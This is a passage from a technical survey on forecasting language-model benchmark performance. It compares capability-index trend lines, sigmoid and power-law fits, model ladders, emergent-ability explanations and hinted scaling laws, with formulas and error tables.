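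On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula, which gives each model a single index value, explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. The errors followed a pattern. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that requires identifying places from images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. An index value is therefore a better guide to a model's general level than to its score on a specialised test.

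### A straight line and its break

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* forecasts capability by fitting a straight line to the capabilities over time of models that were the most capable when they came out. The line rises by 0.55 a year in the paper's original units and reaches about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

The paper also includes a back-test, in which a line fitted to models from before September 2024 underestimated progress over the following year. The researchers chose that cutoff because it was the worst possible one for the method, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

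They also used software to search for a bend in the trend. It found the April 2024 bend mentioned earlier, but the speed-up was a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold of two for an acceleration. In simulated data without any acceleration, the method falsely reported one 38% of the time on average.

Later results give much stronger evidence of the acceleration. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting non-reasoning and reasoning models. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14. The table compares the record-setting models of early 2026 with both lines. Its values for the non-reasoning line are extrapolations, because the last model used to fit that line came out in February 2025.

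| Model | Release date | Index | Reasoning line | Older line, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 | 141.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | 142.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 142.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 143.7 |

By June 2026 the older line was 19 points too low, almost the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The newer line matches these four models closely, but Epoch AI used them to fit it, so the match shows only a small fit error. Its forward prediction begins after June and reaches 169.9 at the end of December 2026, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.3 for a model that sets a record at that date.

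Anyone checking this forecast should take the old and new scores from the same version of the index, because Epoch AI recalculates everything when it adds models or benchmarks. Earlier scores can shift by a few points, according to Globaia, which displays the index on a public dashboard.

### Measuring with a sigmoid and forecasting with one

Owen's back-tests used a sigmoid to predict performance from compute, so errors in its shape or ceiling led to errors in the forecasts for future models. In the index, the sigmoid's ceiling reflects the limit of the benchmark. A model that scores 99% has almost no room left to improve on that benchmark, but the index can keep rising as long as harder benchmarks exist. A plateau on one benchmark is therefore not evidence that AI progress is slowing. A slowdown would appear as a flatter trend in capability, which the sigmoids neither predict nor rule out.

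The two approaches are closer for a single benchmark. If capability rises in a straight line, with r for its yearly increase and t for the years since it was at level K, the formula for the score becomes

score = 1/(1 + e^−(slope × (K + r × t − difficulty)))

This is a logistic curve in calendar time. Its steepness is the slope multiplied by r, so it depends on both the benchmark and the pace of progress. Fitting a sigmoid directly to one benchmark's scores over time estimates only the product, so a forecaster cannot tell which factor has changed when the forecast fails.

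Suppose an imaginary benchmark has a difficulty of 150 on Epoch AI's scale, and scores on it climb from 10% to 90% over 20 index points. The climb takes 3.3 years at 6 points a year and 1.4 years at 14. The older line, which rises 6 points a year, reaches 150 in mid-2027, but GPT-5 reached it in August 2025. For that date, the older line predicts a score of about 7%, while a model at GPT-5's level would score 50%. The sigmoid in this example is exactly right, so the whole error of 43 percentage points comes from the assumed pace of progress.

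The opposite error is also possible. On a new, very hard benchmark, almost all the results lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that its method therefore overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. If so, the method would predict progress on the hardest benchmarks later than it happens, even when the straight line is correct.

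## Predicting a large training run from small ones

Models with published scores differ in data and training methods as well as size. A developer can remove most of the differences in data and methods by training a series of small models the same way and using their results to predict the performance of a larger model also trained that way. Such forecasts have worked with both power laws and sigmoids, sometimes for models trained with thousands of times the compute of the small ones, but only on some benchmarks.

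### GPT-4's coding score

The best-known example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model writes a short function in the Python programming language. A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the formula

average of −ln(pass rate) = D/C^B

where C is training compute. This is close to the power law in log accuracy that Krajewski and colleagues later used, but OpenAI took the logarithm for each problem before averaging. If a model solves one problem in 90% of its attempts and another in 10%, its average pass rate is 50%. The average of −ln(pass rate) is 1.20, which corresponds to a pass rate of only 30%. The formula therefore doesn't directly predict the ordinary test score, which was 67% for GPT-4.

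A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could include only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The models in the fit had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training began.

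GPT-4's pass rate was close to the prediction for the third-easiest group of problems, the only group for which OpenAI published a chart. OpenAI reports that the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It doesn't explain why. The formula lets the pass rate rise to 100%, but the real maximum may be lower, and that difference would show first on easy problems.

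*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) adds a lower limit on −ln(pass rate) to the scaling formula and applies it to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The limit shrank as models got more attempts per problem and was practically zero at about 100 attempts. By this extrapolation, a large enough model would solve every problem at least once in 100 attempts but would still fail some individual attempts.

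OpenAI also accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code by fitting a power law plus a constant to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Scores on Hindsight Neglect, a task that involves judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, were less regular. They had fallen as earlier models grew, so extrapolating them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

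### From compute to loss to accuracy

Meta used a sigmoid to forecast how Llama 3 405B, its 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, would score on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of grade-school science questions. As Krajewski and colleagues describe the method, Meta fitted one curve to predict the loss on the correct answers from training compute, and a sigmoid to predict accuracy from that loss. The small models used at most 10^22 FLOP and the large one used 3.8 × 10^25, almost 4,000 times as much. The forecast slightly underestimated the final score.

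This forecast was easier than the gap in compute suggests. Meta also used its older, larger Llama 2 models to fit the sigmoid, so it had to extrapolate only the loss curve across the full gap. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on ARC-Challenge, and forecasts of scores that close to the maximum are rarely far off.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues took a similar route in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), but predicted the average error over 17 benchmarks. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Their formula is

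average error = G − K/perplexity^B

where G is roughly the error from guessing. Since perplexity is e^loss, the gain over guessing grows as e^(−B × loss). A logistic curve in loss behaves the same way in its lower tail, so for weak models this power law and Meta's sigmoid are almost the same curve. Only the sigmoid bends as accuracy approaches its ceiling.

One study used small training runs to predict the benchmark error of two larger models, one with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens and one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. The small runs took a twentieth of the compute of the large ones. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the predicted average error across benchmarks was within 3% of the actual average on each of three training datasets, but predictions for single benchmarks were often more than 10% off.

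### Model ladders

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict performance on individual benchmarks using less compute. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, 20 is roughly the best balance between model size and training data.

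The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder of small models took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 3.2% of the compute used for the smaller target, 1.3% of that used for the larger, and just under 1% of the two combined. The largest run in the ladder took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the forecasts extrapolated to models trained with about 80 and 200 times as much compute.

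To answer a question, the model computes the loss on each option as a continuation of the question, and the option with the lowest loss counts as its answer. The loss step predicts the loss on the correct option from the number of parameters N and training tokens T. For MMLU the fitted formula is

loss = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/T^0.24

The accuracy step then applies a sigmoid:

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83 × (loss − 0.62)))

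At high loss the sigmoid gives an accuracy of 26%, about the score for guessing among four options. Bhagia and colleagues fitted it to about 1,400 saved copies of the small models from different stages of training. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which keeps the fit from setting the maximum accuracy too low when all the small models score poorly.

In the table, the columns for single steps give relative errors for the smaller target. When tested separately, the accuracy step uses the target's true loss, which a forecaster would not have. The last two columns give the error of the complete forecast in percentage points.

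| Benchmark | Loss step alone | Accuracy step alone | Complete forecast, smaller target | Complete forecast, larger target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
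| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one. On four benchmarks, the predictions were within about two points for both targets. The same ladder also predicted the performance of a model with 32 billion parameters. The errors were larger, but broadly the same benchmarks were easy or hard to predict.

### How the errors of two steps combine

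For small errors,

error in accuracy ≈ error of the accuracy step + slope × error in loss

where the slope is that of the sigmoid at the target's loss. On ARC-Challenge the two errors pointed in the same direction. The smaller target scored about 61.5%. Given its true loss of about 0.75, the sigmoid would have predicted 57%, which is nearly 5 points too low. But the loss step had predicted a loss of 0.80, which took the forecast down by almost 6 points more, to 51%.

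On Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, each step was off by more than 4%, but the errors partly cancelled and the complete forecast was off by only 2%. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss was far too low, but the sigmoid slopes so gradually there that the forecast missed by only three points. A forecast with a small final error may therefore still have large errors in its steps, and these could stop cancelling for the next model.

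Chaining the curves also brings back the problem of a false ceiling. The sigmoid for ARC-Challenge levels off at 100% when the loss reaches zero, but the loss formula for that benchmark never falls below 0.65, where the sigmoid gives about 68%. The complete forecast therefore levels off at about 68% however much compute a developer uses, and the larger target model already scored about 63%. The equivalent plateau for MMLU is about 77%. Both plateaus come from the lower limit in the loss formula, which is hard to estimate from small models, and not from faulty questions or anything else about the benchmarks.

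Variation in a small model's loss can give some warning of a bad prediction. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss of a model with 1.3 billion parameters varied among its last ten saved copies. Benchmarks with more variation had larger errors in the accuracy step, with a correlation of 0.82 for the smaller target. MMLU and HellaSwag, which were among the steadiest, each have more than 10,000 questions, while OpenBookQA has only 500. The correlation is based on ten benchmarks, including WinoGrande and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Bhagia and colleagues had left these two out of the main test because their results were noisy, so the averages above come from benchmarks that already looked fairly predictable.

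When the ladder of small models used only 0.1% of the smaller target's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder improved the predictions more than training the same models for longer.

### A direct power law in log accuracy

In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple argued that predicting loss first, and then accuracy from loss, does more harm than good. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics, and predicted accuracy directly from compute. Their formula is the power law in log accuracy described earlier, with two constants per benchmark. The main test fixed the amount of training text at 20 tokens per parameter.

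They fitted the formula to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, leaving out those that scored within five points of chance, and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They also fitted a broken power law with one break. The table gives the average error on the larger runs, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Power law in log accuracy | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 5.6 |
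| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| WebQS | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LBPP (coding) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The simple power law had the lower average error, but each formula was better on six benchmarks (on SciQ, the broken law was slightly better before rounding). The median errors were nearly equal, at 1.7 and 1.6 points, but the simple law's worst errors were smaller. It was also less sensitive to how many of the larger runs the fit included, which matters to a forecaster who can't afford many of them.

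Krajewski and colleagues then compared both formulas with two-step predictions. The average errors were 1.5 points for the simple power law, 2.0 for the broken one, 4.4 for a two-step method with a straight line from loss to accuracy, and 4.7 for one with a sigmoid. They attribute the gap to errors that build up across the steps, and say that the two-step curves often fitted the small runs better. On average, however, the two-step curves fitted those runs worse. The average fit error was 1.1 points for the simple power law and 1.7 for the two-step sigmoid, so poorer fits explain part of the gap.

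Different groups have also had different errors with the two-step sigmoid. When Krajewski and colleagues used it to extrapolate to at most 6.7 times the compute, it missed by 4.7 points. Bhagia and colleagues had smaller average errors when extrapolating to 80 and 200 times the compute. The two groups used different benchmarks and training data, so neither result shows how the two methods would compare at long range.

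The ladder study also tested a one-step version, which merged both steps into a single formula with seven constants, fitted to the final scores of only 16 models. Its average errors were above 30 points. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to many more runs. Predicting accuracy directly seems to work when the formula is simple enough for the available data. These results are weak evidence on whether an intermediate loss is useful in principle.

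Their formula can also handle different amounts of text per parameter:

−ln(score) = A/N^a + B/T^b

This formula resembles Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, but without the limit. Its average error was 1.8 points when tested on runs above 6 × 10^21 FLOP and on runs with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio tried. A version that predicts the average score over ten benchmarks had an error of 1.2 points, in line with Owen's finding that average scores are easier to predict.

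The training data must stay the same. For a second series of models trained only on C4, a collection of web pages, the formula still described results on eight benchmarks well, but the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics. The experiments did not cover further training after the main run, such as instruction tuning.

### Benchmarks that do not follow the curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the models of Gadre and colleagues on each of their 46 benchmarks. Only 18, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to judge.

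The 39% figure depends on a particular formula. Lourie and colleagues counted a benchmark as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential one used by Gadre and colleagues. They counted sudden, sigmoid-like rises as failures because such rises are hard to extrapolate. A sigmoid might fit some of the failures after the fact, but it couldn't help with benchmarks where scores fell or changed erratically.

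The choice of text for measuring the loss can also reverse a comparison between training collections. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on another web collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4 text. When the loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, switching from C4 text to code reversed which collection looked better.

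Even studies that used the same training text and benchmark could get different results. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' study but followed a clean curve in a second study, which used more answer options. BoolQ scores showed no trend in the second study because the models' losses were too similar. At least some irregular results therefore come from the experiment rather than from the way models improve, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may fix some of the problems.

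These findings conflict less with those of Krajewski and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used one data mixture, chose 12 popular benchmarks and dropped the runs near chance. Lourie and colleagues included many benchmarks on which small models had barely begun to improve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which calls the results of this line of research mixed, cites another finding consistent with this explanation. With the training data held fixed, models with the same loss had the same abilities, even if they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer. A forecaster with a fixed recipe is therefore in a much better position than one who compares different datasets, but still has to check each benchmark.

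### Probability shifting among wrong answers

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the irregularity to the incorrect options on multiple-choice tests. The loss on the correct answer depends only on the probability the model gives that answer, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities it gives the incorrect options.

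Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%. (The remaining probability goes to all the other text that could have followed the question.) The larger model's loss on the correct answer is lower by 1.1, but it gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy on this question, a forecaster would need to know how both probabilities change with compute.

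Schaeffer and colleagues followed the calculation from loss to accuracy on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. It starts with the log probability of the correct answer, converts this to a probability, divides by the total probability of the listed options, and checks whether the correct option has the highest probability. The relationship with compute weakened over these steps, especially once the calculation included the wrong options. They suggest that scaling laws for the wrong answers might also be possible.

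In the ladder study, Bhagia and colleagues tried a measure that includes the wrong options as well as the loss on the correct answer alone. Given the measure's true value for the target model, they could predict accuracy somewhat better, with a relative error of 2.75% instead of 3.6%. But the complete forecasts got worse, with average errors of about 5 points for both targets, and the error on MMLU for the smaller target rose from 0.6 points to 9.

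The new measure hardly changed as models improved. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. The loss step therefore had to be very precise. For the larger target, an error of only 0.6% in that step contributed to a 2.9% error in accuracy.

Averaging over many questions should help if the wrong answers shift independently across questions. This would fit the good results on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two largest benchmarks in the ladder study. Coding tests such as HumanEval avoid the problem because they have no fixed list of wrong answers. That may be one reason OpenAI's simple power law worked so well.

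### Learned predictors

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced fixed formulas with a small neural network trained to forecast benchmark scores. The network learned from 9,504 accuracy curves, covering 66 benchmarks in each of 144 public training runs. The team included all three researchers who wrote the critical analysis of the 46 benchmarks.

The network receives the scores from the early part of a training run, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Ordinary loss averages over those tokens, so a model that is mediocre everywhere can have the same loss as one that is excellent on some text and poor on the rest. The network predicts a range of likely scores, and about 78% of the actual scores fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

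In the test, the network used the first 20% of a run to predict the scores during the rest. Its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves that map loss to accuracy. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves a large advantage by supplying the true loss at every later point. But they used the same curve for every run on a benchmark, so it could not adjust to the earlier scores in the run being predicted.

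That disadvantage probably explains most of the difference. Hu and colleagues also trained a version of the network on only the early scores, without the probabilities. On the ten best-known benchmarks, its average error was 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the full network and 3.6 for the logistic curves. A broken power law with the same information as the logistic curves did about as well as they did, at 3.5. Replacing the sigmoid with another formula therefore made almost no difference here, while using the early scores of the run itself helped a great deal.

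The network handled unfamiliar models better than the formulas did. On a different family of models and on one with a partly different architecture, the errors of the logistic and broken power-law curves were about four times as large as on familiar models. But the network can only be used once the target run is under way. It predicts the end of a run from the first 20%, a fivefold increase in compute, so it doesn't replace a ladder of small models.

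### Proxy metrics

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) keeps the power law but replaces the loss with measures of how well a model predicts each token of a written solution from the tokens before it. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps of the solution well, which gives forecasters something to measure before accuracy starts to rise.

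Each proxy metric is a weighted average, over the tokens of the solution, of a quantity such as the model's uncertainty, the rank it gives to the token that actually comes next, or whether that token is among its top five guesses. Tokens get more weight if, for instance, they are rare or the model is unsure at that point. Ten quantities and eight ways of weighting them make 80 metrics, all computed from one pass through the text.

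The first test ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Loss on ordinary web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the models' scores. A weighted combination of the proxy metrics reached 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the weights. The best single metric reached only 0.54.

Patel and colleagues also tested whether their proxy metrics could predict the score of a future model, which is harder than ranking existing ones. The metrics followed smooth power laws during training. Extending those curves over an 18-fold increase in compute and converting the result to accuracy gave about half the error of existing methods. The prediction still has two steps, but the intermediate measure is closer to the task than general loss is. The method also needs good written solutions. Patel and colleagues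 took theirs from three strong open models without removing the incorrect ones, but human experts would have to help write solutions to problems that no current model can solve.

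## Tasks on which small models score no better than chance

The forecasts in the previous section relied on small models that had already made some progress. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored close to chance, and OpenAI left out problems that its small models never solved. On a hard new benchmark, every available model may score no better than chance, and such scores contain almost no information about when improvement will begin or how fast it will be. Researchers have found several ways to get more information out of weak models, but all require access to the models themselves.

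### What chance-level scores leave open

Suppose the largest existing model, trained with 10^22 FLOP, takes a test of 1,000 four-option questions. Guessing gives an average score of 25%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. A model with a normalised score of 0.02 should get 26.5%, which a forecaster can't reliably tell from guessing.

Many logistic curves with a ceiling of 1 pass through 0.02 at 10^22 FLOP. One has a steepness of 0.5 and a midpoint at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, another a steepness of 1 and a midpoint at 4.9 × 10^23, and a third a steepness of 2 and a midpoint at 7 × 10^22. At 10^24 FLOP they give scores of 0.17, 0.67 and 0.995. Curves with later midpoints fit the data just as well, and so does a flat line. Chance-level scores set a lower limit on the midpoint only if the steepness is already known.

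### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 FLOP or less scored no better than chance, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

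In the Word in Context task, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Chinchilla also scored no better than chance. PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, then scored well above chance, so greater scale was enough to improve performance without changing the general design.

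Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If each token is right or wrong independently, then for an answer of L tokens

exact-match score = (per-token accuracy)^L

The table applies this to a ten-token answer. It assumes the loss on each answer token is 1 at 10^20 FLOP and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Per-token accuracy is e^(−loss).

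| Training compute (FLOP) | Per-token accuracy | Exact-match score | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 13.5% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 10^20 | 36.8% | 0.005% | 0.01 |
| 10^21 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| 10^22 | 77.9% | 8.2% | 16 |
| 10^23 | 88.2% | 28.7% | 57 |
| 10^24 | 93.9% | 53.5% | 107 |

Per-token accuracy improves most between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP, where the exact-match score barely changes. Its improvement is already slowing when the exact-match score starts to rise quickly. A forecaster with only the three smallest models would see perhaps one correct answer among 600.

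The exact-match score here is e^(−10 × loss), and because the loss follows a power law, this is the Gompertz curve described earlier. Anyone who can measure the tiny early scores can therefore predict the jump. The negative natural logarithm of the score is 10 at 10^20 FLOP and 5 at 10^21. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in compute, it reaches 0.625 at 10^24, a score of 53.5%. But at 10^20 FLOP the model needs about 22,000 attempts, on average, for one success.

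Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models' exact-match scores were above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring, though this figure means less if most of the tasks were scored in those two ways anyway. They also created a jump in image classifiers' scores by giving credit only when the model classified several images in a row correctly. They don't claim that all jumps are illusions.

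Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell while the scores stayed flat, but they could not predict from this the scale at which the scores would rise. They also pointed out that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't explain jumps on tasks where the model only picks an option.

Later results support that objection. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability of the correct option on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. That probability, like accuracy, began to improve only once the model's general loss had fallen below a certain level. The scoring explanation is convincing for long answers such as sums, but incomplete for multiple-choice tests.

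### Measuring very low success rates

For tasks with free-form answers, the direct solution is to sample many more answers from small models. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had each model answer a question repeatedly until it succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 times. They divided the number of successes by the number of attempts, and could measure success rates around 10^−5, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

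The researchers trained models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest one's score on the coding test HumanEval. They fitted a Gompertz curve, with the number of parameters in place of compute, and the prediction was off by only 0.05%. But the extrapolation was short. The smaller models included one with 1.5 billion parameters, and since the amount of training text grew with model size, the largest model took at most about 2.6 times as much compute as that one. On some other tasks, scores accelerated faster than the formula allows. The method also fails on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

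In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) instead gave weak models extra training on examples of the task. This raised the threshold, the loss below which models score better than chance, so weaker models could pass it. More examples raised it further. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. On MMLU, GSM8K and two other tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a gap of 0.1 in loss corresponds to about a fivefold difference in compute for a well-planned run at 10^22 FLOP. In the best cases, they could predict the threshold from models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

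### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models and sorted the 14,042 questions of MMLU into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer as

−(1 − p)^2

where p is the correct option's share of the probability that the model gives to all the listed options. Guessing evenly among four options gives −0.56, and confidence in a wrong option gives a score close to −1. A question's difficulty was its average score among models below the emergence threshold, which they placed at about 3 × 10^22 FLOP for MMLU.

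On the hardest questions, scores got worse with more compute and then improved. On the easiest, they improved, got worse and then improved again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out. The average began to improve sharply around the point where scores on the easy questions began to improve for the second time. Wu and Lo found similar patterns on five BIG-Bench tasks, though on one of them scores on the easy questions changed direction at different points.

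A plausible explanation for the decline on hard questions is that slightly better models are misled by traps that don't affect the weakest ones. One question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models assigned an average probability of 18% to the correct option and 29% to an option that would be correct without the "doesn't".

Some of the separation between the groups comes from how the questions are sorted. A question counts as easy if small models happened to favour the right option, so any bias these models share will push the groups apart. But the sorting can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure did not produce the pattern on ARC, HellaSwag or a third task where scores rise steadily. The choice of measure also matters, since the declines disappeared on two of the three tasks Wu and Lo examined most closely when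 they used the correct option's raw probability instead of its share.

Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the threshold:

1. Sort the questions into three groups by difficulty.
2. Fit one polynomial to the scores on the easy group and another to those on the hard group, with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis.
3. Extend both curves and average them.
4. Convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same small models.

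On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise in performance, while a sigmoid fitted to the small models' overall accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the sigmoid's forecast was reasonable but missed the acceleration. On a BIG-Bench task about analogies, the sigmoid stayed flat, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted somewhat too much improvement.

Wu and Lo point out that most earlier sigmoid forecasts, including Owen's back-tests and the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues, included models already past the threshold. Predicting a rise before it begins is much harder than predicting how it will continue, so the two kinds of result aren't comparable.

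Slice-and-Sandwich is still fragile. Wu and Lo set the thresholds by hand, knowing the stronger models' scores. They used a second-degree polynomial for the hard questions and a fifth-degree one for the easy questions because those shapes suited the patterns they had seen. A second-degree curve that falls and begins to level off must later turn upward, so the choice of curve partly builds in the predicted rise. Higher-degree curves give poor forecasts. On MMLU, lowering the cutoff for the fitted models by a factor of 1.6 was enough to spoil the fifth-degree curve's forecast.

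### Hinted scaling laws

The most successful method so far makes the test easier. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of the solution, measured how accuracy rose with the amount of help, and used the pattern to predict how larger models would do without any. They tried three kinds of hint, each with an adjustable level H that is zero for the original test:

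- **Truncation** shows the model the first part of a written solution. H is the fraction shown.
- **Masking** shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. H is the fraction of words left visible.
- **Logit mixing** uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a number called a logit. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to the model's own.

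For the first two, they removed the final answer from the solutions so that models couldn't simply copy it.

The main test used Delphi, an openly released series of models trained in the same way with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Delphi models scored close to zero until about 10^22 FLOP. When half the words of the solution were visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upward scored above 7%. At each hint level, accuracy followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, and revealing more of the solution moved the curve toward smaller models.

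They therefore fitted a single formula to all the models and hint levels together. With C for compute, it can be written as

score = max(F, L + (A − L)/(1 + e^−(u × log10(C) + v × H + w)))

This is a floored sigmoid. F is the floor, the score of models that can't yet do the task. L and A are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid, and the score stays at F until the sigmoid rises above it. The constants u and v measure how much compute and hints help, and w sets the curve's position. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

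The key assumption is that hints and compute are interchangeable at a fixed rate, so raising H by 1 has the same effect as adding v/u orders of magnitude of compute. If v/u is 4, the curve without hints is the curve at H = 0.5 shifted right by two orders of magnitude of compute. The steepness and the exchange rate can be determined from small models' scores with hints, but not from their scores without hints.

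The comparison was a logistic curve with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the same models' scores without hints. The table gives errors in percentage points for the largest model in each family. AIME is a high-school mathematics competition.

| Forecast | Hinted law | Plain sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi on GSM8K, fitted up to 10^20 FLOP, logit mixing | under 3 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 on AIME, fitted to the two smallest models, average of truncation and masking | 3.0 | 88.2 |
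| Median across model families and benchmarks | 4.3 | 21 |

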